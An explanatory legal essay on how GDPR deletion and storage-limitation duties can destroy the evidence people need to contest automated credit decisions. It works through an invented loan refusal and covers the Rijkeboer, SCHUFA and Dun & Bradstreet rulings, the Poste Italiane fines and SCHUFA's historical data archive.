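# Contesting automated decisions when the data must be deleted

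## The right to challenge a decision and the duty to delete data

Europe's main data protection law, the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, lets people challenge certain decisions that software makes about them. It also requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, and these two aims can conflict. Suppose a woman applies to an online lender for a loan in January and its software refuses her. The lender deletes refused applications after six months. In August she learns that a credit agency had confused her record with that of someone with the same name. She asks the lender what data it used and why it turned her down, and it truthfully replies that it no longer holds anything about her. The lender may have followed the rules on deletion, but neither she nor a regulator can now find out what the software did with her application.

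### What a challenge needs

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects for a person, or affect her in a similarly significant way. An organisation may take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) must at least let her obtain human intervention, state her point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards, which Article 22 does not list.

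Article 22 contains nothing about records, but a human reviewer needs the decision record: the data that went in, the model version, its output, the rule the lender applied and any note by an employee. Without it, the reviewer can only rerun the application with today's data and model to see whether the applicant would get a loan now. That may help her, but it doesn't give her contestability, which is the ability to get the January decision re-examined and, if it was wrong, overturned.

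Under Article 15, a loan applicant can request a copy of the data the controller holds on her and, for automated decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved". The controller has a month to answer, or up to three if the request is complex. It may refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, but it has to prove that they are. The legal news site Mondaq reports a Court of Justice ruling that controllers may also refuse abusive requests, in a dispute over a man who signed up on a German company's website and requested his data thirteen days later. A request from an applicant who wants to know why she was refused a loan is very different. But the right to a copy covers data "undergoing processing", so she can't get a copy once the controller has deleted her data.

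Under the accountability principle in Article 5(2), a controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR's principles. This is the closest the GDPR comes to a general duty to keep evidence, but it is loose. For example, EU rules on impact assessments require a lender to assess the risks before it uses automated evaluation of people for decisions of this weight. The assessment must describe the processing, its purposes and the safeguards, but a lender could produce an excellent one and still have no record of what happened in January.

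### What the law removes

Two principles in Article 5(1) of the European Union's regulation, by contrast, favour deletion. Data minimisation, in point (c), limits a controller to the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Storage limitation, in point (e), forbids it to keep data in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. Article 17 turns these principles into a right to erasure, and its first ground is that the data are no longer necessary. The law professor Alessandro Mantelero (2026), in *One-Stop-Shop thematic case digest*, points out that controllers have an obligation to erase data whether or not anyone requests it.

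The GDPR sets no retention periods. Ireland's Data Protection Commission ties them to the purpose of the data. A company that collects data only to identify someone logging in should erase them straight after the login, while data used to prepare a legal claim can legitimately be kept for longer. The retention period therefore depends largely on how the controller describes its purpose. The lender could plausibly choose to describe its purpose as deciding on applications, a purpose that ends on the day of the decision, or as deciding on applications and dealing with complaints about them, which lasts for as long as complaints can reasonably arrive.

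Article 11 can also put a record out of an applicant's reach. A controller that no longer needs to identify people does not have to keep extra identifying information just to comply with the GDPR. Suppose the lender removes the names from its refused applications and keeps the rest to test its model. The figures behind the applicant's refusal still exist, but if the lender can show that it cannot tell which row is hers, she loses her right of access unless she provides information that identifies it, such as an application number.

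### Where the two sides meet

The drafters foresaw some of this conflict. Article 17(3) lists exceptions to the right to erasure, two of which are relevant here.

Point (b) covers processing that EU or national law requires. If a banking statute orders the lender to keep loan files for five years, that requirement overrides the duty to delete. The lender could also argue that the GDPR's own accountability principle requires it to keep her file, since the GDPR is EU law. But the principle is a weak basis for keeping a particular file because it specifies neither the data nor how long to keep it.

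Point (e) covers processing that is necessary "for the establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims". The wording does not restrict this to the controller's claims, so it also covers the applicant's. But the exception only lifts the duty to erase and does not require anyone to keep the data. A lender may therefore keep the file if it expects to win a lawsuit, or let its deletion schedule run if it would rather not have the evidence.

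Article 18 can require a controller to continue storing data for the person's sake. It provides for restriction of processing, under which the controller stores the data but may do almost nothing else with them. Under Article 18(1)(b), a person whose data the controller has processed unlawfully can oppose erasure and ask for restriction instead. Point (c) fits the loan applicant almost exactly, because it covers data that the controller no longer needs but the person requires for a legal claim. Once she has obtained restriction, the controller may use the data only with her consent, for legal claims, to protect another person's rights or for important reasons of public interest, and must tell her before lifting the restriction.

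Article 18 does not define "legal claim", so it is unclear whether a complaint to the lender under Article 22 already counts as one. A passage on sensitive data in the GDPR's preamble covers claims in out-of-court procedures as well as claims in court, which favours a broad reading. Timing is the bigger obstacle, because she has to ask for restriction while the file still exists. To do that, she would have had to suspect in June something she did not learn until August.

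The preamble also discourages the obvious remedy of keeping everything in case somebody asks. Under Recital 64 (gdpr-info.eu, *Recital 64 Identity Verification*), a controller should not keep personal data for the "sole purpose" of being ready for requests that might come. Recitals guide the interpretation of the articles but do not bind by themselves, and this one does not cover a controller with another genuine purpose, such as a lender that keeps decision records to check its model for errors or to defend itself in court.

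### Rijkeboer: a city that deleted the trail

The European Court of Justice directly addressed deletion that prevents access in *Rotterdam v Rijkeboer* (2009), which interpreted the 1995 data protection directive that the GDPR later replaced. Mr Rijkeboer had moved away from Rotterdam and wanted to know who had received his old address from the city. In October 2005 he asked for details of all disclosures of his data in the previous two years, including the recipients and what they had received. The city told him only about the most recent year, because an automated system had erased the older records. Dutch law required the city to keep details of disclosures for one year, but his basic data, such as his name and address, could stay on file for a long time.

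A district court sided with him, the city appealed, and the Dutch Council of State asked the Court of Justice whether the one-year limit was compatible with the right of access. The city and four governments (Dutch, Czech, Spanish and British) argued that the right exists only in the present, so once an authority has lawfully erased data, there is nothing left to access. The lender makes the same argument to the loan applicant.

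The Court rejected it, concluding that the right of access "must of necessity relate to the past". It reasoned that a person needs access to check that data about her are correct and that the controller has handled them lawfully. If the data are wrong or were handled unlawfully, she can have them corrected, erased or blocked, object to their use, or sue for damages. Those remedies are of little use if she cannot learn what has already been done with her data.

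How far into the past is a matter of balance. Member states set the period, and it has to strike a fair balance between the person's interest in protecting her privacy, including by going to court, and the burden that storage puts on the controller. The Court named several things that they may weigh:

- the time limits for bringing a lawsuit
- how sensitive the basic data are
- how long the controller keeps the basic data
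- how many recipients there are.

Frequent disclosures to many recipients could make it an excessive burden to store the disclosure records for a long time. In this case, the Court found that keeping those records for one year, while keeping the basic data much longer, was not a fair balance unless the controller could show that longer storage would be an excessive burden. It left the Dutch courts to check this.

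Advocate General Ruiz-Jarabo Colomer had advised the Court to go further. He argued that erasing someone's address protects that person because it removes the risk of misuse, while erasing the record of who received the address protects the recipients because it also erases their identities and intentions. He concluded that the duty to delete is secondary to the right of access, and that both kinds of data should have the same storage period. The Court adopted neither conclusion. It did not rank the right and the duty, and it treated the storage period of the basic data only as a useful guide.

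*Rijkeboer* is encouraging for the loan applicant but leaves questions open. A decision record resembles a disclosure log, since both are evidence of what a controller did with someone's data, and the time limit for lawsuits would be a sensible guide to how long to keep either. But the Court was considering a case in which the log was deleted long before the data, whereas a lender that deletes the whole application after six months deletes both together. The Advocate General discussed that situation as a separate hypothesis and thought such deletion lawful only with certain guarantees; the Court did not rule on it. Nor did the Court say what a person should get when the record is already gone. The GDPR's right of access now expressly covers past disclosures, through the words "have been or will be disclosed", but the clause on automated decisions has no equivalent wording.

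### A ban, or a right that somebody has to use

How much evidence the lender must hold from the start depends partly on a disputed phrase at the start of Article 22, which gives people "the right not to be subject to" serious decisions that are solely automated. On one reading, this bans organisations from taking such decisions outside the three exceptions, whether or not anyone complains. On the other, the right applies only once the person invokes it, like the right to object in Article 21.

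The arguments for reading Article 22 as a ban seem better than those for reading it as a right that a person must invoke. Unlike Article 21, Article 22 has no procedure for objecting. The consent exception would be odd if the decision were allowed anyway until somebody protested. The right to contest also applies only to decisions that fall within the exceptions, so if other decisions were lawful until challenged, the people subject to the least justified decisions would have no express right to human review. The other reading is supported by the word "right" and by Article 22's position in the chapter on people's rights, directly after the right to object.

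Data protection authorities read Article 22 of the GDPR as a ban in their joint guidelines on automated decisions, and the Court of Justice agreed in December 2023 in one of its judgments on the German credit agency SCHUFA. That largely settles the current law, though the European Commission has since proposed rewording the article.

The difference matters considerably for record-keeping. Under a ban, the lender must be able to show for any refusal that an exception covered it or that an employee had a real part in it, so it has a reason to keep evidence from the day of the decision. Recital 64 does not prevent this, because the lender keeps the evidence to prove that the refusal was lawful, not to answer a request that may never come. If the right applied only once the applicant objected, the lender would have nothing to prove until then and would not have needed any file it had already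 deleted.

Even the ban only partly helps her, because evidence that a decision was permitted doesn't show that it was correct. The lender can satisfy Article 22 with a time-stamped note that she ticked the consent box, even if it has deleted the credit data that would show it confused her with her namesake.

### How controllers use the legal-claims exception

Nobody seems to have measured how often controllers keep data because a person might need them for a claim. The best recent evidence on erasure is *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities. During 2025, 32 authorities contacted 7,943 controllers, and 764 answered. Answering was voluntary in many countries, so the sample probably leans towards more conscientious controllers.

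More than a dozen of the authorities reported problems with how controllers used the exceptions to erasure. Some controllers applied an exception automatically, without looking at the individual case. Some did not record why they had refused a request, and some could not say how many they had refused. But the authorities that carried out formal enforcement found the refusals justified overall. The report lists legal claims among the five exceptions in Article 17(3), but its findings on individual exceptions concern freedom of expression, legal duties and public health. It therefore supports a general suspicion that controllers apply exceptions carelessly, but does not show whether they overuse or neglect the exception for legal claims.

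The EDPB's findings on restriction are more useful. Controllers did not always restrict data while they considered an erasure request, or after they had lawfully refused one. The EDPB is concerned about misuse of the retained data, not about people who want their data kept. But the good practices it collected include letting people request access before erasure and warning them that no access request can succeed afterwards. Such a warning would help most people more than Article 18 does, because they need no legal knowledge to use it.

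It would not have applied to the loan applicant, who never asked for erasure. She is probably typical, since most of the controllers had received no erasure requests in two years, and job applicants and applicants for public services were among the people less likely to send one. Controllers delete such files on a schedule, if they have one. Some small controllers could not work out the right retention period, one applied its longest period to everything, and some did not tell people how long they would store the data, although the GDPR requires it. One controller moves expired data to a separate system that employees cannot access and permanently erases them a month later. The EDPB mentions this as a solution for back-ups, but it would also give someone who complains late another month, if somebody was allowed to retrieve the file.

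Decisions by data protection authorities show how the legal-claims exception works in practice. Mantelero read 551 cross-border decisions on erasure, up to January 2026, for a digest that the EDPB commissioned. Most are about marketing emails and disused accounts. Where legal claims come up, the controller typically wants to keep the data and the person wants them deleted. The Czech authority accepted that a company may keep order data for as long as buyers can bring claims or an inspection is possible. The Danish authority refused to let a shop keep a customer's account active for two years in case she complained about a product, because she could complain by email or telephone. French decisions allow "intermediate storage" of the data the controller needs and require it to delete the rest.

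A German case in the digest sets the clearest limit on keeping data for possible lawsuits. An internet platform had collected data on a user it suspected of breaking its rules, but hackers turned out to have posted the material. In January 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Karlsruhe held that, once the incident was closed, an abstract possibility of future lawsuits did not justify further storage. The ruling protected the user, who wanted the data deleted. A refused loan applicant would want her data kept, but a lender could cite the same reasoning to explain why it had kept nothing. Her best reply is that a refusal is not a closed incident while she can still sue over it, but the file would be gone by the time she made that argument.

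## A refused loan: what a person needs to show that the decision was wrong

Suppose the lender had kept the loan applicant's file. Whether it would help her depends on what went wrong in January, because a lender can reach a wrong refusal in several ways, and each leaves its traces in a different record. Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. The applicant asked for €10,000, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 600. Its model worked out her score like this:

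- 390 points to start with, as for every applicant
- plus 280 for her yearly income of €28,000, at ten points per €1,000
- minus 40 for her postcode
- minus 60 for an unpaid debt that the credit agency reported.

That adds up to 570, so the software refused her. Real scoring models are often much harder to work out, but they can go wrong in the same ways.

### Five ways the refusal could be wrong

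**A false input.** The debt belongs to someone with the same name. Without it she would have scored 630 and got the loan. To prove this she needs the data as the lender received them in January, because the agency may have corrected its own file since then. The correction helps her with the next lender, but if the agency overwrites the old entry, it also destroys its evidence of the mistake. The lender's copy contains personal data about both her and the other person, who does owe the debt.

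**A misapplied rule.** Suppose instead that the debt is hers, but the lender lowered its threshold to 560 on 1 January and the software kept using 600. Her score of 570 should have passed. To show this, she needs her score, the threshold the software used and the dated policy. Only the score is personal data, so data protection law gives the lender no reason to delete the other two.

**A model error for people like her.** The 60-point deduction may be too large. If borrowers with one unpaid debt repay as reliably as other borrowers who score 40 points more, the deduction should have been 20, and she should have scored 610. To show this, she needs other borrowers' repayment histories. A table of repayment rates would also do, if someone made it before deleting the histories and grouped borrowers in a way that allows this comparison. Even then, there is least evidence just below 600, where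 she needs it, because the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

A loan refusal can be wrong because it rests on an unlawful ground. Suppose the lender deducted points for the applicant's postcode, where most people belong to one ethnic minority, and cannot justify the deduction. Without it she would have scored 610. The list of inputs would reveal the deduction, but to show that it falls mainly on one group, she needs data on other applicants' ethnic origin. The lender probably never collected such data, and data minimisation discourages it from starting.

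**No real human review.** The lender may reply that an employee confirmed the refusal. If the log shows that the employee had the file open for eight seconds and has not overturned a refusal all year, the review was a formality. The log contains the employee's personal data, and the employee has an interest in having it deleted. A review like this brings the refusal under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, which may get the applicant a genuine review, though it doesn't show that she deserved the loan.

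### Advice for next time

Many researchers would have the lender give her a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the result, such as "with €3,000 more income you would have passed". This is true, since the extra income would bring her to 600, and it is useful as recourse, meaning advice on how to get a better decision next time. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contestability, which aims to change a past one. Offering recourse also means treating the refusal as correct. If the applicant gets a pay rise, she may well get a loan next year, but her namesake's debt will still be lowering her score by 60 points.

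The counterfactual "Without the unpaid debt you would have passed" is equally true and would have exposed the mistake at once. But researchers who design these methods for recourse look for changes a person can make, and nobody can undo a past debt. A lender that chooses explanations for their value as advice will therefore tend to leave out the debt, the entry that matters most here.

Huang and Grote call counterfactuals an inefficient tool for finding errors in data or computation. They propose letting people test their own counterfactuals on the model a limited number of times. That would help the applicant only if she already knew about the debt entry, since otherwise she wouldn't think to test what would happen without it.

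### Why an explanation is weak proof

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) makes a more general case against relying on explanations. They call a decision epistemically correct if the applicant's true data warrant it. Approval is warranted if people with those data actually repay with a probability above the lender's threshold, and refusal is warranted otherwise. The lender's decision can differ because the recorded data are false or because the model estimates the probability badly. They then ask whether a person can show such an error by combining an explanation with common sense.

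The counterfactual, in which someone who earns €31,000 and is otherwise identical to the applicant gets the loan, does not by itself show that the refusal was wrong. Even if two such similar people should get the same answer, as common sense suggests, the mistake could be the other person's approval. A small difference may also justify different answers, since a lender can properly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently.

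LIME, which fits a simple linear formula to a model's behaviour around one case, gives her even less evidence. If it showed that asking for a larger loan would raise her chances, she could reasonably suspect that the model is inaccurate for somebody similar to her, but the inaccuracy might be too small to change anyone's decision. Freiesleben and his co-authors prove a comparable limit for Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which a model nearly always gives the same answer.

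This seems right, although an explanation can help by accident. If it mentions an unpaid debt that the applicant knows she doesn't have, she learns that the decision used a false input. Her proof is that false input, not the explanation that led her to it.

Freiesleben and colleagues ask for three other kinds of evidence. One is evidence that input values were incorrect. The lender should tell people which data it used and let them run the model on a limited set of alternatives. If the applicant can prove that the debt isn't hers, and the model gives her 630 without it, a lender that trusts its model has to accept that the refusal was wrong. Another is evidence the model didn't use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job starting in February. She has the contract, but she needs the list of inputs to show that the lender left it out.

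The remaining kind is predictive multiplicity. The lender could train a hundred models by the same procedure, all about equally accurate, changing only fairly arbitrary choices such as the random seed. Suppose 40 of them would approve her and 60 would refuse her. Only one answer can be correct, so at least 40 of the models are wrong about her. A lender that picked one of the hundred at random would have at least a 40% chance of picking a model that is wrong about her.

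The split among the models shows that her result depended on an arbitrary choice, which is a decent reason to look again. It does not mean that her refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong, because if refusal is the correct answer, the lender's model got it right. Agreement among the models would also prove little, because if they all learned from data that exaggerate the risk of an unpaid debt, all hundred would refuse her.

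To train those models in August, the lender would have to keep its training data, which is other people's repayment histories. If it trained them alongside its own model, it could store "40 of 100" with her refusal and would not need the histories for this purpose again.

### Trade secrets and other people's privacy

Lenders will object, with some reason, that all this reveals their models. If each query returned a score, three well-chosen queries would reveal most of the invented lender's formula, and applicants could learn which answers to falsify. Both proposals limit the queries, and a lender could also return only "approved" or "refused". Under the GDPR's preamble, trade secrets can limit what a person receives, but they don't justify refusing her all information.

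The objection is weak when an applicant challenges a false input, since testing that takes one rerun of the model with the debt removed, but much stronger when the applicant challenges the model itself. In that case, a regulator or a court's expert could examine the model and the repayment histories without giving either to the applicant.

Other people's privacy is a harder obstacle. Freiesleben and his co-authors note that the lender could show a refused applicant the most similar real applicant who got a different decision, but they prefer artificial comparisons because using real applicants raises privacy concerns. This makes discrimination harder to prove, because an invented applicant from another postcode can show how the model behaves but not that the lender treated an actual person better.

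### A checklist for the record

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, proposes ten questions that a decision record should answer so that someone with only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, tell how far to rely on it, work it out again and challenge it. Brandes developed the questions for decisions about objects, such as whether to release an image, and only for matters that no agreed rule settles mechanically. A score that software compares with a threshold arguably falls outside that scope, so applying the questions to a loan stretches them, but they still make a good checklist.

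| Question | Answer for the refused loan | Could the lender delete it without loss to a challenge? |
|---|---|---|
| What did someone ask for? | A loan of €10,000 | No |
| Why was the matter unsettled? | Nobody knew whether she would repay | Yes |
| On what material did the lender decide? | Income, postcode and reported debt, with sources and dates | No, but it could delete payslips if she has copies |
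| Who or what decided? | The model version and the employee | No, but a staff code could replace the employee's name |
| Under which rule, and how did the lender apply it? | Score 570, threshold 600, policy version | No |
| What was the result, and how long does it hold? | Refusal, and any bar on applying again | No |
| What does the result not establish? | That she is a bad payer | Yes, unless other lenders can see the refusal |
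| What must stay true for the result to hold? | That the debt is hers | No |
| Can someone work the decision out again? | Yes, with the stored inputs and model, but not the employee's judgment | No |
| Where and on what grounds can she challenge it? | The complaints address and deadline | No, but it is standard text without personal data |

Brandes's list of what a challenge needs leaves out the ability to recompute the decision. For a loan it belongs on the list, because the applicant proves that the false debt changed the result by rerunning the model. The rest of the list is encouraging, because the lender can delete most of the paperwork and the remaining personal data would fit on a few lines. But those data cover only this decision, so they will not prove that the model is wrong about a whole group.

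A complete record can also be false. Brandes points out that nobody can tell this from the record alone, and cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues falsifying records. An outsider has to check the items the record cites, or compare it with a record from a party the decision-maker doesn't control. For the applicant, that second record could be the credit agency's log of what it sent to the lender in January.

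### When several organisations hold the file

A second organisation's records can thus support a challenge, but they can also make it harder to know whom to ask. The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, dealt with a case where the records were split between two organisations in two decisions of 7 October 2026. An employee of Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company, had applied for a BancoPosta loan, which Poste offers and Deutsche Bank provides, and the bank had refused her.

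Rijo (2026), in *Italy fines Poste Italiane €48,000 over BancoPosta loan privacy notice*, quotes a loan applicant's complaint that the bank had entered her existing financial commitments and net income into a platform that Poste's loan staff could open. The application form had no field for her salary, because Poste gave the bank that figure directly. In its privacy notice, the bank mentioned credit information from the Italian company CRIF and promised to send Poste only the outcome.

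If the salary figure was wrong, the proof was at Poste. If the commitments were wrong, it was in the credit information system, and if the bank had misapplied its own rules, it was at the bank. According to the bank, as Kerry Thornhill summarises in Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds* (2026), the applicant hears only the final outcome, through Poste. The bank can use a free-text field to tell Poste the reason so that Poste can explain it. The entry she objected to was therefore also the most likely source of an explanation.

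The two companies' contracts described each as the other's processor, a company that handles data on another's behalf. The Garante found that both were controllers, and that their notices should have told applicants that both companies received their data. It fined Poste €48,000 and Deutsche Bank €33,000; imgpress' *Prestiti BancoPosta sanzione di 48mila euro a Poste Italiane* (2026) also reports the second fine. Poste had defended its short notice by citing "privacy fatigue". But someone who had read only that notice would naturally send an access request to Poste, which did not make the decision.

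The employee had asked both companies to delete her data, and both did so during the investigation. This met her objection that colleagues could see the data. But if the deleted data included the figures behind the refusal, she also lost her means of showing that one of those figures was false. Restriction of processing could have hidden the figures from colleagues while preserving them.

According to the site Contestability, the Garante did not find that any decision was automated, and it did not assess whether the reasons she received were adequate. The case is therefore not evidence about automated decisions as such.

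In the invented case, too, the applicant is only one of several people who might want parts of the record erased:

| Item in the record | Who might ask for its erasure | Challenge that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Credit agency data as the lender received them | The applicant, because they are false about her; the namesake, because the debt is hers | False input |
| Income and postcode used | The applicant | False input, and any rerun of the decision |
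| Score, with the threshold applied and the dated policy | The applicant, for the score only | Misapplied rule |
| Model version | Nobody directly, though people in its training data may want their data removed | Model error, and any rerun of the decision |
| Other borrowers' repayment histories | Those borrowers | Model error |
| List of inputs and deductions | Nobody, since it holds no personal data | Unlawful ground |
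| Other applicants' ethnic origin, if the lender has it | Those applicants | Unlawful ground, where the deduction is indirect |
| Log of the human review | The employee | No real human review |
| Messages between the lender and an intermediary | The applicant or the employees who wrote them | Any challenge that depends on who supplied a figure or made the decision |

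## SCHUFA: credit scores, deletion periods and old data

If the woman in the loan example lived in Germany, the credit agency that confused her with her namesake would probably be SCHUFA, a private company in Wiesbaden that holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population. According to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), people regularly undergo a credit check when they open a current account or sign a mobile phone contract. If a lender relies on SCHUFA, the decision record is split from the start, because the lender knows the score and how it used it, but only SCHUFA has the data and the model behind the score.

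SCHUFA estimates how likely a person is to pay by comparing her data with those of groups of people who had a similar profile in the past. Put simply, if 97 out of 100 people with a similar profile paid, she scores about 97%. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, reports that the score uses general data (such as date of birth, gender and the number of addresses a person has used in business), past payment defaults, credit applications in the previous year, the amount of credit in use, the length of the credit history and sometimes the address.

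A company may report an unpaid debt to SCHUFA only after two reminders, the first at least four weeks before the report. SCHUFA also requires that the person has been told a report is possible and has not disputed the debt. These conditions wouldn't have helped the loan applicant, since the reminders would have gone to her namesake.

German data protection law sets no specific storage periods for credit agencies either, so their trade association, Die Wirtschaftsauskunfteien, sets them in a code of conduct. Under the published periods, SCHUFA deletes debt collection claims and data on settled loans three years after payment. Until July 2026, most people would have assumed this meant that SCHUFA erased the data.

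### Two judgments on the same day

On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided two disputes about SCHUFA. In both, people had complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who supervises SCHUFA, and had gone to court when he refused to act. The CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), covers both.

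The scoring case, C-634/21, began when a lender refused someone a loan. The applicant asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and a rough outline of its method but kept the weighting secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise nobody would owe the applicant a proper explanation, because the lender doesn't know how the score was calculated, and SCHUFA, which does know, would not have made the decision.

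This puts SCHUFA under Article 22, and the Court left the Wiesbaden court to check whether German law provides a valid exception to the ban. SCHUFA now has a strong reason to keep a record of each score it sends out, because it may have to explain the score and have a human re-examine it. In September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority followed the judgment, finding that the risk indicators of another credit agency, KSV1870, were prohibited automated decisions (PPC Land, *SCHUFA faces injunction over shadow database on 69 million consumers*, 2026).

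The other judgment, the CJEU's *SCHUFA Holding (Discharge from remaining debts)* (2023), concerned people who had gone through insolvency. At the end of the procedure, a German court can release a person from their remaining debts. The public insolvency register shows this discharge for six months, but SCHUFA copied the entries and, following its code of conduct, kept them for three years.

The Court held that a private agency may not keep data on a discharge for longer than the public register does. The discharge is meant to let a person return to economic life, but SCHUFA treats it as a negative factor in the score. The German legislature had set the register's period at six months, so after that the person's interests outweigh those of lenders. SCHUFA must then delete the entry as soon as possible, and an industry code cannot justify a longer period. The Court left the German court to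 decide whether SCHUFA may hold its own copy during the six months.

The two judgments can conflict. Suppose a court discharges a man from his debts on 1 March, and the register drops the entry on 1 September. In July a bank refuses him a loan because of his SCHUFA score, and in October he asks SCHUFA to explain it. SCHUFA owes him an explanation, but it had to delete the most important input, the discharge entry, in September. Without that entry, SCHUFA can't recalculate the July score, and he can't check whether, for example, SCHUFA recorded the wrong discharge date or counted the old debts as still open.

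This conflict is limited. The Court objected to longer storage because the discharge keeps lowering people's scores. A copy that no lender can see, and that SCHUFA uses only to explain the July score, does not harm the man in this way, and the exception for legal claims could plausibly cover it. But the Court did not rule on such a copy. An agency that deletes everything after six months can truthfully say that it followed the Court's ruling, and it has no incentive to look for a better solution.

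### What an agency has to explain, and what it can keep secret

The scoring judgment established that a credit agency can owe an explanation, but did not settle how much the explanation must contain. The Court addressed that question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency later gave her information that made her look like a good payer, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

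The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency claimed trade secrecy, and in 2019 a federal court found that it had breached the right of access. The agency still gave her no further information, the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and the woman had to sue again. More than five years had passed since the 2019 ruling by the time the case had gone to Luxembourg and come back. A record kept for only two years, or even five, would have expired while she was still fighting for access to it.

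The Court held that she can require the agency to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach its result. A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed account of every step, because most people could not use either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data about her would have led to a different result.

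That suggestion is a little worrying because it describes a counterfactual explanation, which can leave a false input undiscovered. But the Court tied the right to explanation to the person's ability to contest the decision, and an agency that picked only the variations that make good advice would not serve that purpose. The word "actually" also matters for record-keeping, because an agency that has replaced its model since the refusal can't explain what it applied unless it has kept the old version, or at least a good description of it.

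The Court held that if an agency believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or somebody else's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests and decides how much the person gets to see. An Austrian law normally excluded access if it would endanger a business secret, and the Court found that a country cannot decide the balance in advance like this.

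The agency therefore no longer decides whether its own claim to trade secrecy is justified. The person may still not see the weights, but an independent authority does, and can notice if the explanation doesn't match them. The authority can't weigh a trade secret against the person's interests if the agency has deleted the data and the model to which the secret relates.

### The German rulings of October 2026

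German courts had long let SCHUFA keep much of its scoring method secret. In January 2014 the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, ruled that SCHUFA had to tell people which data it held and what had gone into their scores, but could keep the formula secret, including the weights. The same court considered the question again in four cases on 21 October 2026.

In 2023 each of the four claimants received a letter from SCHUFA listing their stored data and the scores that SCHUFA had sent to its customers over the previous twelve months, with the date, the value and a risk rating for each type of data. The letter also gave the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. The claimants wanted to know how these fitted together, and they and SCHUFA disagreed about how much each type of data affected the scores. In October 2025 the Higher Regional Court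 of Dresden ruled at least partly in the claimants' favour, and SCHUFA appealed.

SCHUFA won all four appeals, but Rijo's account of the written judgments makes the outcome look much better for consumers than those wins suggest. The Federal Court of Justice rejected the general claim that explaining how SCHUFA weighs data would reveal a protected algorithm. If a score really decided whether a bank or shop would deal with somebody, SCHUFA has to explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other, and it can't refuse merely by calling the method a business secret.

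SCHUFA won because the duty to explain applies to scores that were decisive, and the Dresden court has to check this for each score separately. The claimants must also rewrite two parts of their requests, which the judges found too vague. The judges doubted whether the right to an explanation covers the base score, the one people know best. This makes sense under the scoring judgment, since lenders don't receive the base score and so can't draw strongly on it.

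Most of the evidence on whether a score was decisive is at the bank. The 2023 letters show which score SCHUFA sent to which bank and on what day, but only the bank's files can show whether an employee looked at anything else before refusing. The Federal Court of Justice named six higher regional courts that had required too much proof from consumers, which should make it easier to prove that a score was decisive. But a claimant whose bank has deleted its file on a refusal from 2022 may have little to show the judges in Dresden, however little proof they require.

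Three weeks before the rulings, Ruth Janal, a law professor at the University of Bayreuth, argued in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung* (2026) that German civil courts were mostly finding new reasons for their old case law instead of rethinking it in light of the European judgments. The criticism of six appeal courts suggests that she had a point. Some lower courts had already changed their approach. In January 2026, a court in Wiesbaden ordered SCHUFA to explain to one person individually the factors behind a score of 85.96%.

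Since March 2026, SCHUFA has used a new score with twelve criteria, such as the age of the oldest credit card, and people can look it up free of charge. The new score shows their current standing, but a claimant who was denied a loan in 2023 needs the old score, calculated by the old method from the old data.

### The archive

On 15 July 2026, the public broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA keeps a second collection of data alongside its official database. According to Reuter's summary of their findings in *Schufa speichert alte Datensätze über Millionen von Menschen* (2026), it contains records of old loans and credit cards, seizures of assets, private insolvencies, and debts that people had often paid off years earlier.

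SCHUFA confirmed that it has a collection of historical consumer data. The records are up to ten years old and cover nearly every consumer a company has ever enquired about, and a spokesman called 68 million people a realistic figure, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Schufa speichert historische Daten von Verbrauchern*. What SCHUFA kept differed from what people had been told.

| Data | What people could expect | What SCHUFA keeps in the archive |
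|---|---|---|
| Settled loans and paid collection claims | Deletion three years after payment | Historical records, for at most ten years |
| Discharge after insolvency | Deletion after six months, under the 2023 judgment | The reporters list private insolvencies; SCHUFA gives no separate period |
| A bank's credit enquiry, with the data sent and the score | A list of scores from the previous twelve months | At most five years |

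The second row is potentially the most serious for SCHUFA. If the archive contains discharges that left the public register years ago, SCHUFA has to explain how keeping them is compatible with a judgment against it. But an insolvency can leave records other than the discharge, and neither SCHUFA nor its critics have said which kinds of record exceed which limit.

SCHUFA uses the archive mainly for backtesting, which Ernicke explains in *Schufa*. SCHUFA picks a past date and calculates the score a consumer would have received that day under the new method. Since it knows what happened afterwards, it can check whether the new score would have predicted later payment problems. To test the score on January 2021, for example, it needs each person's file as it stood then, including debts it has since removed from the official database.

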